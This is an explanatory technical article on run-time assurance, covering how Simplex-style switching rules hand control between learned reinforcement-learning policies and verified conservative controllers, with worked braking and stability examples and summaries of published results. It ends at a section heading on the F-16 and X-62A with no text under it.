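# Switching between a learned policy and a conservative controller at run time: average performance and worst-case safety

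## How a learned policy and a conservative controller share one machine

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands for motors, brakes or valves. Some robots, aircraft and cars have two. One is a *learned policy*, which is trained and performs well on average but has no proof of safety. The other is a *conservative controller*, such as a braking routine, a simple rule or a feedback law that engineers have verified. It is slower, but its makers trust it to prevent disasters. A *switching rule*, a test that runs at every control step, determines which controller is in charge. Control passes to the conservative controller at a *takeover* and returns to the learned policy at the *hand-back*. *Run-time assurance* is the general practice of monitoring an unproven controller in operation and overriding it when needed.

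Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write that the method lets a designer "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety". This fairly describes the design work, since one team can build for speed while another builds for safety. It is less true of the finished machine, where the trade-off depends on the switching rule. The machine usually loses some performance each time the conservative controller takes over, and it runs some risk whenever the learned policy stays in control.

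### Why a good average says little about the worst case

Engineers often obtain a learned policy by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. At each time step the program observes the state of the machine and its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The designers choose the reward to stand for what they want: metres of progress, say, less a penalty for jerky steering. A *policy* is the mapping from observations to actions. The *return* is the total reward over a run, and average performance is the mean return over many runs. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the usual textbook form, in which later rewards count for less:

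R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and training changes the policy so as to raise the expected value of R.

A policy can have an excellent average score and still fail disastrously on rare runs. Suppose a policy scores 100 on every run except one in 10,000, when it crashes and scores −1,000. Its mean return is 99.89. A cautious policy that never crashes and always scores 95 has a mean almost five points lower, so training will favour the policy that crashes. The designers could lower the score for a crash, but it would have to fall to about −50,000 before the cautious policy ranked higher, and the learned policy would still need to crash often enough during training to learn from it.

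More testing does not help much either. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial aviation standard, which requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. As a rule of thumb, a test campaign without a failure supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about three divided by the number of hours tested. Demonstrating the aviation standard this way would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those of the test, and a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training and use, would invalidate it.

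The *worst case* is the worst outcome possible within a stated set of conditions, such as all road surfaces from dry to wet and all stationary obstacles, regardless of how often each condition occurs. As Phan and colleagues point out, the worst case for a program that plays Go is a lost game, so it is reasonable to care about the average. For a program that drives a vehicle, the worst case includes injured people.

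### Sha's Simplex architecture

The arrangement predates the current interest in neural networks. Lui Sha, then at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, wanted to help factory managers who were afraid to update their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

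The standard protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers and take the majority's output. This guards against a broken computer but doesn't make upgrades easier, because of what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the upgraded ones are outvoted. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

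Their solution, the *Simplex architecture*, was to let the two programs differ and judge the new one by how the plant behaves under its control. The new program runs the plant as long as the plant stays within permitted states, and a trusted controller is ready to take over. To demonstrate this, they connected a personal computer to an inverted pendulum (a pole that falls over unless something keeps moving its base) and invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran, even if their changes contained bugs. The changes could improve the balancing but could not make it worse than before. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the same design to a deposition process used in making computer chips.

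Sha later described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with sorting. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts the list, and the system checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, the system runs a slow program that has been verified. The output is therefore always correct and usually quick.

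Physical control is harder than this in one respect, because there is often no way to check whether a steering command is "correct". According to Sha, it is enough to check where the command would lead. The system refuses a command if it might take the machine to a state where the simple controller could no longer stabilise it, and accepts the command otherwise. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The elaborate controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary controller can stabilise.

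This reasoning applies to any unverified component, and Sha even counts a hospital patient pressing the button of a morphine pump as one. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral dissertation that Sha supervised, described the idea most generally as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A neural network fits the unverified role as well as a factory upgrade did, and engineers have used it that way. *Real-DRL* (Sha, 2025) pairs a reinforcement-learning "student" with a "teacher" built from a physical model and a trigger that manages the two, on machines that include a real four-legged robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also proposes *Simplex* as the run-time layer, with the stated aim of limiting the learned controller's authority without trying to make the controller itself fully verifiable.

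The conservative controller has to work even when the learned policy's software fails, which depends partly on how the two share hardware. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, note that the hardware and software that run neural networks are built for speed in the average case, so an answer sometimes arrives late. This hardware and software also give attackers a large target. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the neural controller on one virtual machine and the monitor and safe controller on another, strongly isolated from each other on a single chip. With this setup, a late answer is another reason for the safe controller to take over.

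### The recoverable set

A machine that is breaking no safety rule now may already be unable to avoid breaking one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid hitting it. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the conservative controller can still keep the machine from breaking a safety rule.

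Phan and colleagues define the recoverable set as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the machine stays in whenever the conservative controller acts for one step. Suppose a ground rover's conservative controller brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration a. The rover's stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2a), and the recoverable set consists of all states in which that distance is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. A better conservative controller has a larger recoverable set. If the rover could brake twice as hard, it could get twice as close to an obstacle at the same speed before the conservative controller had to intervene.

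Suppose the machine starts inside the set. At each step, the switching rule predicts where the learned policy's proposed action would lead. If the predicted state is inside the set, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise the conservative controller acts, which by definition keeps the machine inside. Either way, the machine is in the set at the next step, and so at every later one. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the learned policy is, and it holds even for a policy designed to crash the machine. But the conservative controller must take over while the machine is still inside the set. Even one step outside, it may be unable to prevent a crash.

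Safety also depends on the prediction. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a switching rule for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They inserted faults that drove the robot off course, and had the rule look one control step (0.05 s) ahead. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis, the rule kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the physical robot, whose wheels slip and motors lag, the same rule let it stray by between 5 and 11 m. Looking ten steps ahead was nearly enough. The robot stayed within the limit in every configuration they tried only when the rule looked fifteen steps (0.75 s) ahead, and then it never strayed more than 0.69 m.

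The longer lookahead added *margin*, the distance inside the edge of the recoverable set at which the takeover happens. Margin compensates for model errors, sensor noise and delay, but it also makes takeovers earlier, including ones that would have turned out to be unnecessary. Jäger and colleagues found the figure of fifteen steps by trying values, not by deriving it from a theory of the robot's errors, and they leave replacing it with a certified bound to future work. Until then, the proof applies only to the equations, so the evidence for the robot itself comes from the experiment.

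Designers can rarely compute the exact recoverable set, so they work with an estimate. An estimate that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small is safe but sacrifices performance unnecessarily. Mathematical verification tends to produce estimates that are too small, because each step of the calculation rounds towards caution and the rounding adds up. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues report in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* that a machine using the resulting sets switches to the conservative controller much more often than necessary. Some of the performance it loses therefore adds no safety, and is lost only because the designer does not know exactly where the recoverable set ends.

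### What the switching rule can watch

A switching rule needs a signal, and there are three main kinds.

The oldest switching rule uses a model to predict when the machine is about to leave the recoverable set. Phan and colleagues list several ways to make this prediction. The designer can shrink the set by the furthest the machine could travel in one step and switch at the smaller boundary, or simulate one step ahead. If the machine's response is uncertain, the designer can compute all the states it might reach and check whether any lies outside the set. Such a rule can come with a proof, but the proof is only as good as the model. Laboratory systems with neural controllers provide examples, including proofs for returning control to the learned policy. The rule can also require heavy computation. Jäger and colleagues moved most of it to the design stage, where it took about 100 minutes on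 a laptop for each candidate controller. Their rule then needed an average of 0.03 ms in each 50 ms control period.

Where no usable model exists, a designer can train a second network to estimate the risk. This approach dates back to at least 1998, when Ferreira and Krogh, in *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, used neural networks to estimate the states from which each controller could stabilise the system. They built the estimates into a Simplex switch that held a submerged vessel at its level. A learned estimate takes little computation and can cover machines too complicated for exact analysis, but it adds an unproven component to the switching logic, which was supposed to have none. Nesti and colleagues advise certifying such a network in some way before letting it control the switch.

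A rule can also trigger on unfamiliar inputs, such as camera images or sensor readings unlike those in the training data, or on signs of high uncertainty in the network's output. Such a rule needs no physics and directly addresses distribution shift. However, an input can be unfamiliar without being dangerous, or dangerous without being unfamiliar. A street full of carnival floats may be safe to drive through slowly, while an ordinary street with a child behind a parked van is not safe at 20 m/s.

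Designers can use more than one signal to trigger a takeover. A physical failure changes how the machine responds, so a recoverable set computed for the intact machine may no longer apply. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore keeps the usual boundary test and adds a monitor that triggers a takeover when the machine's behaviour departs too far from the model.

Whatever signal it uses, the switching rule can make a *needless takeover*, intervening when the learned policy would have been safe, or a *missed takeover*, failing to intervene when the policy would have been unsafe. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. Only a better signal or a better conservative controller reduces both. Which error matters more depends on the machine. In Hobbs and colleagues' example of lift doors, failing to notice a person in the doorway is nearly intolerable,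 while reopening for no reason is only a nuisance, since people could take the stairs.

Missed takeovers are also easier to count than needless ones, since they tend to end in accident reports. A needless takeover is hard to identify because once the conservative controller has acted, nobody sees what the learned policy would have done. Engineers have to reconstruct that in simulation, or run many trials with the override off in a setting where a crash would do little harm.

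### Switching controllers and adjusting a single action

A switch is one kind of *safety filter*, a mechanism that checks each proposed action and changes it only when it would be unsafe. A switch discards the unsafe action and gives control of the machine to another controller, while other filters leave the learned policy in control and alter the action as little as possible.

A small calculation, adapted from Hobbs and colleagues, shows the difference between an adjusting filter and a switch. A car moves at speed v towards a wall at distance d, in units where the hardest possible braking is an acceleration of −1. It can still stop as long as h = 2d − v² is not negative. An adjusting filter limits how fast h can shrink, and in its simplest version this caps the car's acceleration at h/(2v) − 1. At speed 2 and distance 10, the cap is 3, which is more than the engine can deliver, so the filter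 changes nothing. At the same speed and distance 4, the cap is zero, so the car may coast but not accelerate. The filter requires half braking at distance 3 and full braking at distance 2. A switch without margin would leave the learned policy in control until distance 2 and then brake fully.

The adjusting filter therefore intervenes earlier and more gently, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every control step. Jäger and colleagues warn that for complicated machines the solver may fail or finish late. A switch only has to make a yes-or-no decision, and its fallback can be a manoeuvre that people have rehearsed and understand. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, suggests that a self-driving car might steer to the side of the road and stop. A filter that corrects one action at a time might never produce such a manoeuvre, because it takes many coordinated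 steps.

Researchers disagree about what causes chatter, the rapid flickering near the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues attribute it to switching and recommend an adjusting filter instead, while Jäger and colleagues attribute it to adjusting filters, whose constraint can toggle on and off near the boundary, and recommend switching. Both groups seem right about badly tuned examples of the method they criticize. The usual remedy for a switch is to delay the hand-back until the machine is well inside the recoverable set.

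As a compromise, a system can blend the two controllers' commands, giving the conservative one more weight as danger grows, but the commands may cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the blend may drive into the tree. Jäger and colleagues mention such cancellation among the reasons blended controllers are hard to certify.

### What switching costs on average

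A short formula keeps the accounts. Let f be the share of time that the machine spends under the conservative controller, r_L the reward per second that the learned policy earns, r_C the reward per second under the conservative controller, n the number of switches per second and c the cost of each. Then, approximately:

average return per second = (1 − f) × r_L + f × r_C − c × n

The easiest of these quantities to measure is f. Hobbs and colleagues recommend comparing how intrusive different designs are by counting the seconds each spends under backup control. The value of f can be very small. Jäger and colleagues had a neural network trained on human driving drive their robot around an urban test track. The backup controller took over three times in three runs, never for more than 1.05 s, excluding some spurious takeovers at the start and finish. The loss per switch covers the effects of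 the handover itself, such as wear on the actuators, an interrupted task, or a passenger thrown against the seat belt. Theorems bound the total loss for some linear systems, but for other systems it has to be measured.

In the formula, r_L should be the learned policy's average reward while it is in control of the combined machine, not its average from tests in which it ran alone. The two can differ because the switching rule removes the learned policy from states near the edge, where it may earn quite different rewards. Suppose that alone it earns 10 per second for 90% of the time and 4 per second for the remaining 10%, when it is close to obstacles, for an average of 9.4. If the conservative controller takes over for exactly that 10% and earns 3 per second, the combined average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3, a loss of 0.1. Using 9.4 for r_L instead of 10 gives a combined average of 8.76 and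 an apparent loss of 0.64, about six times the true loss.

The learned policy's solo average can also understate how much reward the override loses. A racing policy, for example, may earn most of its reward at the limit of grip, which is just where a cautious rule hands control to the conservative controller. So r_L has to be measured in the states where the rule leaves the learned policy in charge, preferably in runs with the rule switched on, since takeovers also change which states the machine reaches next.

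### A worked example: braking on dry and wet roads

Suppose a car under a learned policy is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle in its lane, perhaps a delivery van about to pull away. The conservative controller brakes. The car covers 4 m in the 0.2 s before the brakes take effect, then v²/(2a) before it stops, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. On a dry road the car can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 4 + 400/12 = 37.3 m. On a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs 4 + 400/8 = 54 m.

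Under an early rule, the conservative controller takes over if the obstacle is still there when the car is 54 m away, and under a late rule it waits until 37.3 m. Most obstacles move, so suppose that 40% are still there at 54 m and 5% at 37.3 m. Suppose also that each takeover adds 5 s of travel time, including braking, handing back control and getting up to speed again.

| | Early rule (54 m) | Late rule (37.3 m) |
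|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per 100 encounters | 40 | 5 |
| Average time lost per encounter | 2 s | 0.25 s |
| Obstacle stays, dry road | stops with 16.7 m to spare | stops just in time |
| Obstacle stays, wet road | stops just in time | hits it at about 11.5 m/s |

The same formula gives the impact speed. Under the late rule, the car has 33.3 m left after the delay. Braking at 4 m/s² over that distance reduces v² from 400 to 133 m²/s², so the impact speed is about 11.5 m/s, or 42 km/h.

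On a dry road, the early rule is no safer than the late rule. The early rule takes over in 40 of 100 encounters. In 35 of those, the obstacle would have cleared by the time the late rule had to act, and the late rule handles the other five safely. The early rule still loses eight times as much travel time as the late rule on dry days, because it is set for the assumed worst case, a wet road.

Suppose that one encounter in a hundred happens on a wet road, and that the obstacles still there at 37.3 m stay put. Over 2,000 encounters, the late rule then has one collision and saves 3,500 s, just under an hour. A designer who compares mean returns will choose the late rule unless the reward function penalizes a collision at 42 km/h more than an hour's delay. Most people would consider the collision far worse, but the car's safety would then depend on the penalty somebody chose and on a guess about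 how often it rains.

If the car can tell wet roads from dry ones, it can use the 54 m rule on wet roads and the 37.3 m rule on dry ones, which reduces the average loss to 0.27 s per encounter with no collision in either condition. Jäger and colleagues do something similar for bends by using only the recoverable sets that match the curvature of the path ahead. Together, these sets leave more room than a single set valid for every curve. With a road sensor, the worst case has to include a false "dry" reading in the rain. The designer also has to limit which conditions the worst case covers. Adding ice, with braking at 1 m/s², raises the stopping distance to 204 m, and a car that brakes for everything still in its lane at that distance would make little progress through a town in any weather.

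## Laboratory systems with a neural controller and a verified backup

In the braking example, the learned policy regained control of the car after every takeover, but in early versions of Simplex, once the unverified controller had proposed a dangerous action, it stayed off until a person re-enabled it. That suits a factory upgrade, but a robot halfway through a delivery would have to continue in its slow mode and might not finish. Phan and colleagues designed the Neural Simplex Architecture to remove this limitation. It adds a test for returning control to the learned policy, which is a neural network, and retrains the network after a takeover so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake.

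### How Neural Simplex switches and retrains

The main test machine is a simulated ground rover, a disc 20 cm across that has to reach a target through a field of 12 round obstacles. Its conservative controller brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must stop the rover at least 0.2 m short of any obstacle. Every 0.1 s, the switching rule checks one step ahead for an *unrecoverable* action, one that would take the rover out of the recoverable set. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to stop, and the rule adds a 0.01 m margin for anything the sensors might miss, so the conservative controller takes over when the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle falls below 0.41 m. The rover then stops, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives that way until control can return to the network.

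The rule for handing control back to the network requires more than a recoverable next action, because the action after that may be unrecoverable. On the rover, hand-back waits until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. This includes a margin of 0.4 m, the distance the rover covers in five steps at full speed. On two other test machines, the rule simulates the network for ten steps and hands back control only if none of them would cause a takeover. Neither choice affects the safety proof, because the takeover test runs again on the next step. Phan and colleagues also found that the exact distance or number of steps made little difference.

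While the conservative controller drives, the network keeps proposing actions that the rover doesn't carry out. For each one, a simulator works out where it would have led a step later and assigns a reward: −20,000 if it would have triggered a takeover, +10,000 if the rover would have reached the target, and otherwise a penalty that grows with the distance to the target. Reinforcement learning then updates the network. Phan and colleagues could have trained it to copy the conservative controller instead, but it might then have become just as slow. (Training only on actions that an override has corrected has a different problem, since the network never learns which actions to avoid.)

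### Results on a rover, a pendulum and an insulin pump

The second test machine is an inverted pendulum on a cart, whose conservative controller is a verified feedback law. The third is an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Its conservative controller switches the pump off if blood glucose would otherwise fall below 4 mmol/L. Switching off is the most it can do, because the pump cannot remove insulin, so it must take over before a harmful dose is given. For these two machines, Phan and colleagues stopped the initial training early so that the networks would make mistakes.

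| | Rover | Pendulum | Artificial pancreas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with switching on | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs with a takeover | 456 | 28 | 250 |
| Steps under the conservative controller | 70,974 | 4,477 | unclear |
| Network alone: runs with an unrecoverable action, per 1,000, before and after retraining | 100 → 8 | 976 → 0 | 1,000 → 0 |
| Network alone: mean return, before and after retraining | −9,137 → −684 | 1,711 → 4,547 | 824 → 2,402 |

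With switching on, the simulated rover never left its recoverable set. The proof predicts this result because the simulation uses the same equations as the switching rule.

The pendulum spent less than 0.5% of its time under the conservative controller. The rover needed a takeover in fewer than 5% of runs, but those runs spent an average of 156 steps under the conservative controller, longer than an average run of the network alone, which lasted 139 steps. How much the takeovers reduced reward is unknown, because Phan and colleagues report the return of the network alone, before and after retraining, but not that of the combined system.

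The gains from retraining look larger than they are. The pendulum's mean return rose by a factor of 2.7 and the pancreas's by 2.9, but each run ended at the first unrecoverable action, so the retrained networks simply had more steps in which to collect reward. Per step, the pendulum's return rose from 8.4 to 9.1 and the pancreas's from 3.8 to 4.8. The safety gains are more impressive. The pendulum network failed in 976 of 1,000 runs on its own, yet only 28 of 2,000 runs with switching and retraining needed a takeover, so most of the repair must have happened early on. In the pancreas test, all 250 takeovers came in the first 400 runs. (Phan and colleagues give the number of retraining updates there as 61, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers, since each should have produced at least one.)

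On the rover, the retrained network reached the target in 970 of 1,000 runs, up from 865. Partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates, it triggered fewer takeovers than at the start but had a slightly worse mean return. Ordinary training was much less efficient. After another three million steps of it, the network still took an unrecoverable action in 78 of 1,000 runs, compared with 8 after about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining's concentration on samples from states near the edge of the recoverable set. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so part of the improvement may be specific to that layout.

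In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues tested Neural Simplex on a simulated microgrid, a local power system with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The voltage has to stay within 3% of 480 V. On its own, the neural controller brought the voltage to its target in 84 ms on average, compared with 116 ms for the conservative controller, a standard voltage regulator. In 100 ordinary runs the conservative controller never had to take over, so switching did not reduce performance. They then searched 100,000 starting states for small changes that would mislead the neural controller, and found five. All five led to a voltage violation when the neural controller ran alone, but none did with switching on.

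They also measured how early the takeover comes by substituting a controller that kept raising the voltage. Without switching, this controller broke the limit after an average of 130.2 steps. The backup took over after an average of 127.4 steps, about three steps (9 ms) sooner. Such a small margin reduces performance very little, but it depends on an accurate model of the microgrid.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes Neural Simplex as a limited form of communication from the safe controller to the complex one. It extends the idea beyond control commands by applying a richer form of this communication to perception, the software that interprets sensor data.

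### Checking a backup plan at every step

Neural Simplex needs a verified conservative controller, and verifying one may be impractical for a machine with complicated physics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. The backup can be another neural network, or even a faulty program, because a trusted checker examines its output each time.

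At each step, the learned policy proposes one command, and the backup adds the commands that follow it to form a plan. The checker simulates the plan and accepts it only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that the machine stays safe throughout and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever. A group of aircraft, for example, could end up flying in circles that do not cross. If the checker accepts the plan, it stores the plan and the machine carries out the first command. If the checker rejects the plan or runs out of time, the machine carries out the next command from the previously stored plan.

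Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. Under the safety theorem, the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a permanently safe plan and the checker never accepts a plan that isn't permanently safe. This holds because the stored plan is safe at the start, following it for one step leaves a safe remainder, and the checker replaces it only with another safe plan.

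A checker that rejected everything would satisfy that theorem, so the second one, the transparency theorem, gives three conditions under which the machine always carries out the learned policy's command. Every command from the learned policy must leave the machine with some permanently safe plan, the backup must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the checker must accept every permanently safe plan. In practice the second condition is the hard one to meet, and a poor backup causes needless takeovers rather than accidents.

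In one test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. The checker rejected ten plans, all the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the limit of 1.7. A second test used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. Their backup was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 ft of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 ft apart, against a limit of 1,500 ft. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone kept them 5,342 ft apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly much straighter and pass at 1,600 ft.

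The drawback is the amount of computation the checks require. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop. If the laptop simulates 15 aircraft one after another, it can look only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second decision period, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A late check is safe because the stored plan takes over, but if checks were often late, the learned policy would rarely be in control.

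*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) lists Black-Box Simplex as safe only if all safe states are also recoverable. Black-Box Simplex's safety theorem does not need that condition, so the caveat seems to apply only to a checker that simulates the plan for a limited time and ignores what happens afterward.

### Learning the switching rule

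Miller and colleagues look for the best switching rule instead of the best backup. They argue that the usual rule, which keeps the machine inside the recoverable set, can be far too cautious. For example, a machine might have two safe states, "home" and "away". The conservative controller keeps the machine at home, but would crash it if it took over in away. The learned policy moves the machine back and forth between the two. Only home is recoverable, so the usual rule never lets the learned policy act, although it could run permanently and safely.

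The best rule achieves this gain safely only because the learned policy comes back from away. If retraining changes that behavior, or the policy handles an input badly, the machine crashes. The recoverable-set rule would have been safe with any learned policy.

To find the best safe rule, Miller and colleagues give a reward for each step, such as 1 point whenever the unproven controller is in charge, and replace the reward in every unsafe state with a penalty:

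p = −r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

The largest reward for a single step is r_max, γ is the discount factor and n is the number of states. The total reward of any run is at most r_max/(1 − γ). A fixed rule that reaches an unsafe state does so in fewer than n steps, because otherwise it would revisit a state and loop forever. Even after discounting, the penalty is then larger than the maximum total reward, so an unsafe rule always has a negative total. The theorem follows. If the best rule under the new reward has a total of zero or more, it is safe and its total is as high as any safe rule can achieve. If its total is negative, no safe rule exists.

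For a realistic machine, n is so large that the penalty would be unusable. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues therefore replaced n with the maximum number of steps in a run. With γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485 points, while a run can earn at most 200. They then trained a neural network to decide when to switch. The theorem covers the best possible switching rule, which training only approximates, so the evidence that the trained network is safe comes from testing.

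The table shows the share of time each rule left the unproven controller in control, averaged over 100 randomised runs per scenario. The reachability rule computes every state the machine might reach within a short time and switches to the backup controller if any is forbidden.

| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind one vehicle | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a turning vehicle | 56.6% | 7.4% |
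| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following another past obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither rule allowed a violation in these runs. By a common rule of thumb, 100 runs without a violation support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3% per run. The learned rule was also faster, taking about 6 ms per decision for the four followers, compared with 876 ms for the reachability rule. It performed worse than the reachability rule in both scenarios where followers on flat ground had to avoid an obstacle, which Miller and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

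The share of time that the unproven controller is in control is also a poor measure of performance. The unproven controllers in these tests were hand-written formulas, and the one for cruise control alternated between full acceleration and full braking. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the car for staying in the right position behind the lead car, the learned switching rule used that controller only 5.6% of the time.

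### Proving more of the recoverable set at run time

Another way to reduce needless takeovers is to keep the recoverable-set rule but enlarge the set. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a small set of states proven to be recoverable and extends it during operation. If a proposed action would lead outside the set, the software tries to prove that the conservative controller could recover from there. If the proof succeeds, the software adds the new states to the set and allows the action. If the proof fails, the software can search for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set and add it to the conservative controller as a patch.

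The tests used a simulated racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits, with a conservative controller that steers to the middle of the track and stops. The software extends the area it has covered by proving that a small region around each new state is safe. The first lap needed many proofs, but later laps needed about 40 each because the car kept returning to places already covered. With the smallest region size tested, the car needed 2,945 successful extensions and 123 interventions by the conservative controller over 7.5 laps. With a size four times larger, it needed only 803 extensions but 268 interventions, because larger regions are harder to prove safe.

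Each proof took up to a second, compared with about 10 ms for an ordinary switching check. A machine that cannot wait can switch to the conservative controller and finish the proof later, so that the result is ready next time. Patching took much longer, with ten simulated laps taking 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing it in a simulator before deployment. The 2026 agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* also suggests basing switching decisions on reachability calculations that the machine can finish in the time available.

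Jäger and colleagues avoid proofs during operation by combining recoverable sets computed in advance for different bends. Their delivery robot has two conservative controllers, a slow one with a large recoverable set and a faster one with a smaller set. The learned policy stays in control as long as either controller could recover the robot. After a takeover, the slow controller can start the recovery and the fast one can finish it. In simulation, using both controllers let the robot stray up to 0.71 m from its path before a takeover, compared with 0.60 m and 0.66 m with each controller alone.

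With a lookahead of ten steps, each controller alone kept the physical robot within its 1 m limit, but the pair let it exceed the limit in 3 of 43 takeovers. The violations occurred when control passed directly to the faster controller. The extra freedom seems to have used up margin that had compensated for errors in the model.

### Why hand-back is hard

Maderbacher and colleagues also tested their method on two connected water tanks. One of the unproven controllers kept the inflow open all the time, and once the tanks were nearly full, control alternated rapidly between it and the conservative controller. Such *chattering* wears out valves and motors and, worse, can make the system unstable even if each controller works perfectly on its own.

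Suppose the state of a machine is a pair of numbers (x, y), and both controllers are meant to bring it to (0, 0). At each step, the first controller turns (x, y) into (3y, 0), and the second turns it into (0, 3x). The closed-loop matrices, which describe the machine under each controller, are A1 = [[0, 3], [0, 0]] and A2 = [[0, 0], [3, 0]]. Either controller alone brings any state to (0, 0) within two steps. The runs in the table start from (1, 0), and in the alternating case the second controller acts first.

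| Step | Second controller only | Alternating | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 1.5) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (9, 0) | (2.25, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 27) | (0, 3.375) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (81, 0) | (5.06, 0) |

Used alone, each controller removes the error in two steps. The first step replaces one of the error's two numbers with three times the other and sets the other to zero, and the second step clears what remains. Alternating the controllers at every step prevents that second step, so the error grows by a factor of 9 every two steps. Blending the commands also fails, because the average of the two matrices makes the error grow by a factor of 1.5 at every step.

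A correct takeover test limits the damage. Suppose the machine fails if x or y exceeds 10 in size, and the second controller is the conservative one. That controller can recover from any state where x is at most 3.33 and y is at most 10. From (0, 3), the learned policy proposes (9, 0), which is outside that set, so the switching rule rejects the action and the conservative controller brings the state to zero. This is why Phan and colleagues can say that the hand-back test does not affect safety. But the error can still grow inside the set. For instance, if the network's output arrives late at every other step, alternation can take the machine from (0.1, 0) to (0, 2.7) before the rule rejects an action. The machine performs badly on the way and ends up where an error in the model would do the most harm.

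One remedy is a minimum time between switches, or *dwell time*. In the example, two steps are enough, because each controller then finishes its work before the next switch. In general, if a controller's error after τ steps is at most Cλ^τ times its starting value, with λ below 1, the designer can choose τ so that Cλ^τ is below 1. With C = 3 and λ = 0.9, τ must be at least 11 steps. The minimum should apply only to the conservative controller's turn, because guaranteeing the learned policy 11 steps as well would prevent the conservative controller from taking over when necessary.

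The other remedy is to use separate thresholds for takeover and hand-back, as the rover does (0.41 m and 0.81 m). If hand-back in the two-number example requires both numbers to be below 1, the conservative controller keeps control at (0, 3) and reaches (0, 0) a step later. Waiting longer lowers performance, though only slightly on the microgrid, where it also had the unexpected benefit of allowing more retraining. Damare and colleagues tried three hand-back thresholds there, which kept the conservative controller in charge for an average of 8, 13 or 18 steps (26 to 58 ms). The retrained network still failed on some of the five misleading inputs after the shortest stays, but on none after the longer ones.

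Jäger and colleagues hand control back to the learned policy once the robot is well inside a region where the conservative controller steadily reduces a measure of the error. Moving the hand-back threshold between 80% and 100% of that region's boundary had no consistent effect. They argue that switching inside the region is stable however often it happens, so no dwell time is needed. But that argument requires the learned policy to reduce the same measure of error, which they have not proved for their neural network. In the two-number example, each controller is stable on its own, but the system still diverges when it alternates between them, because no single measure of error shrinks under both.

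## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance and the AI-flown X-62A

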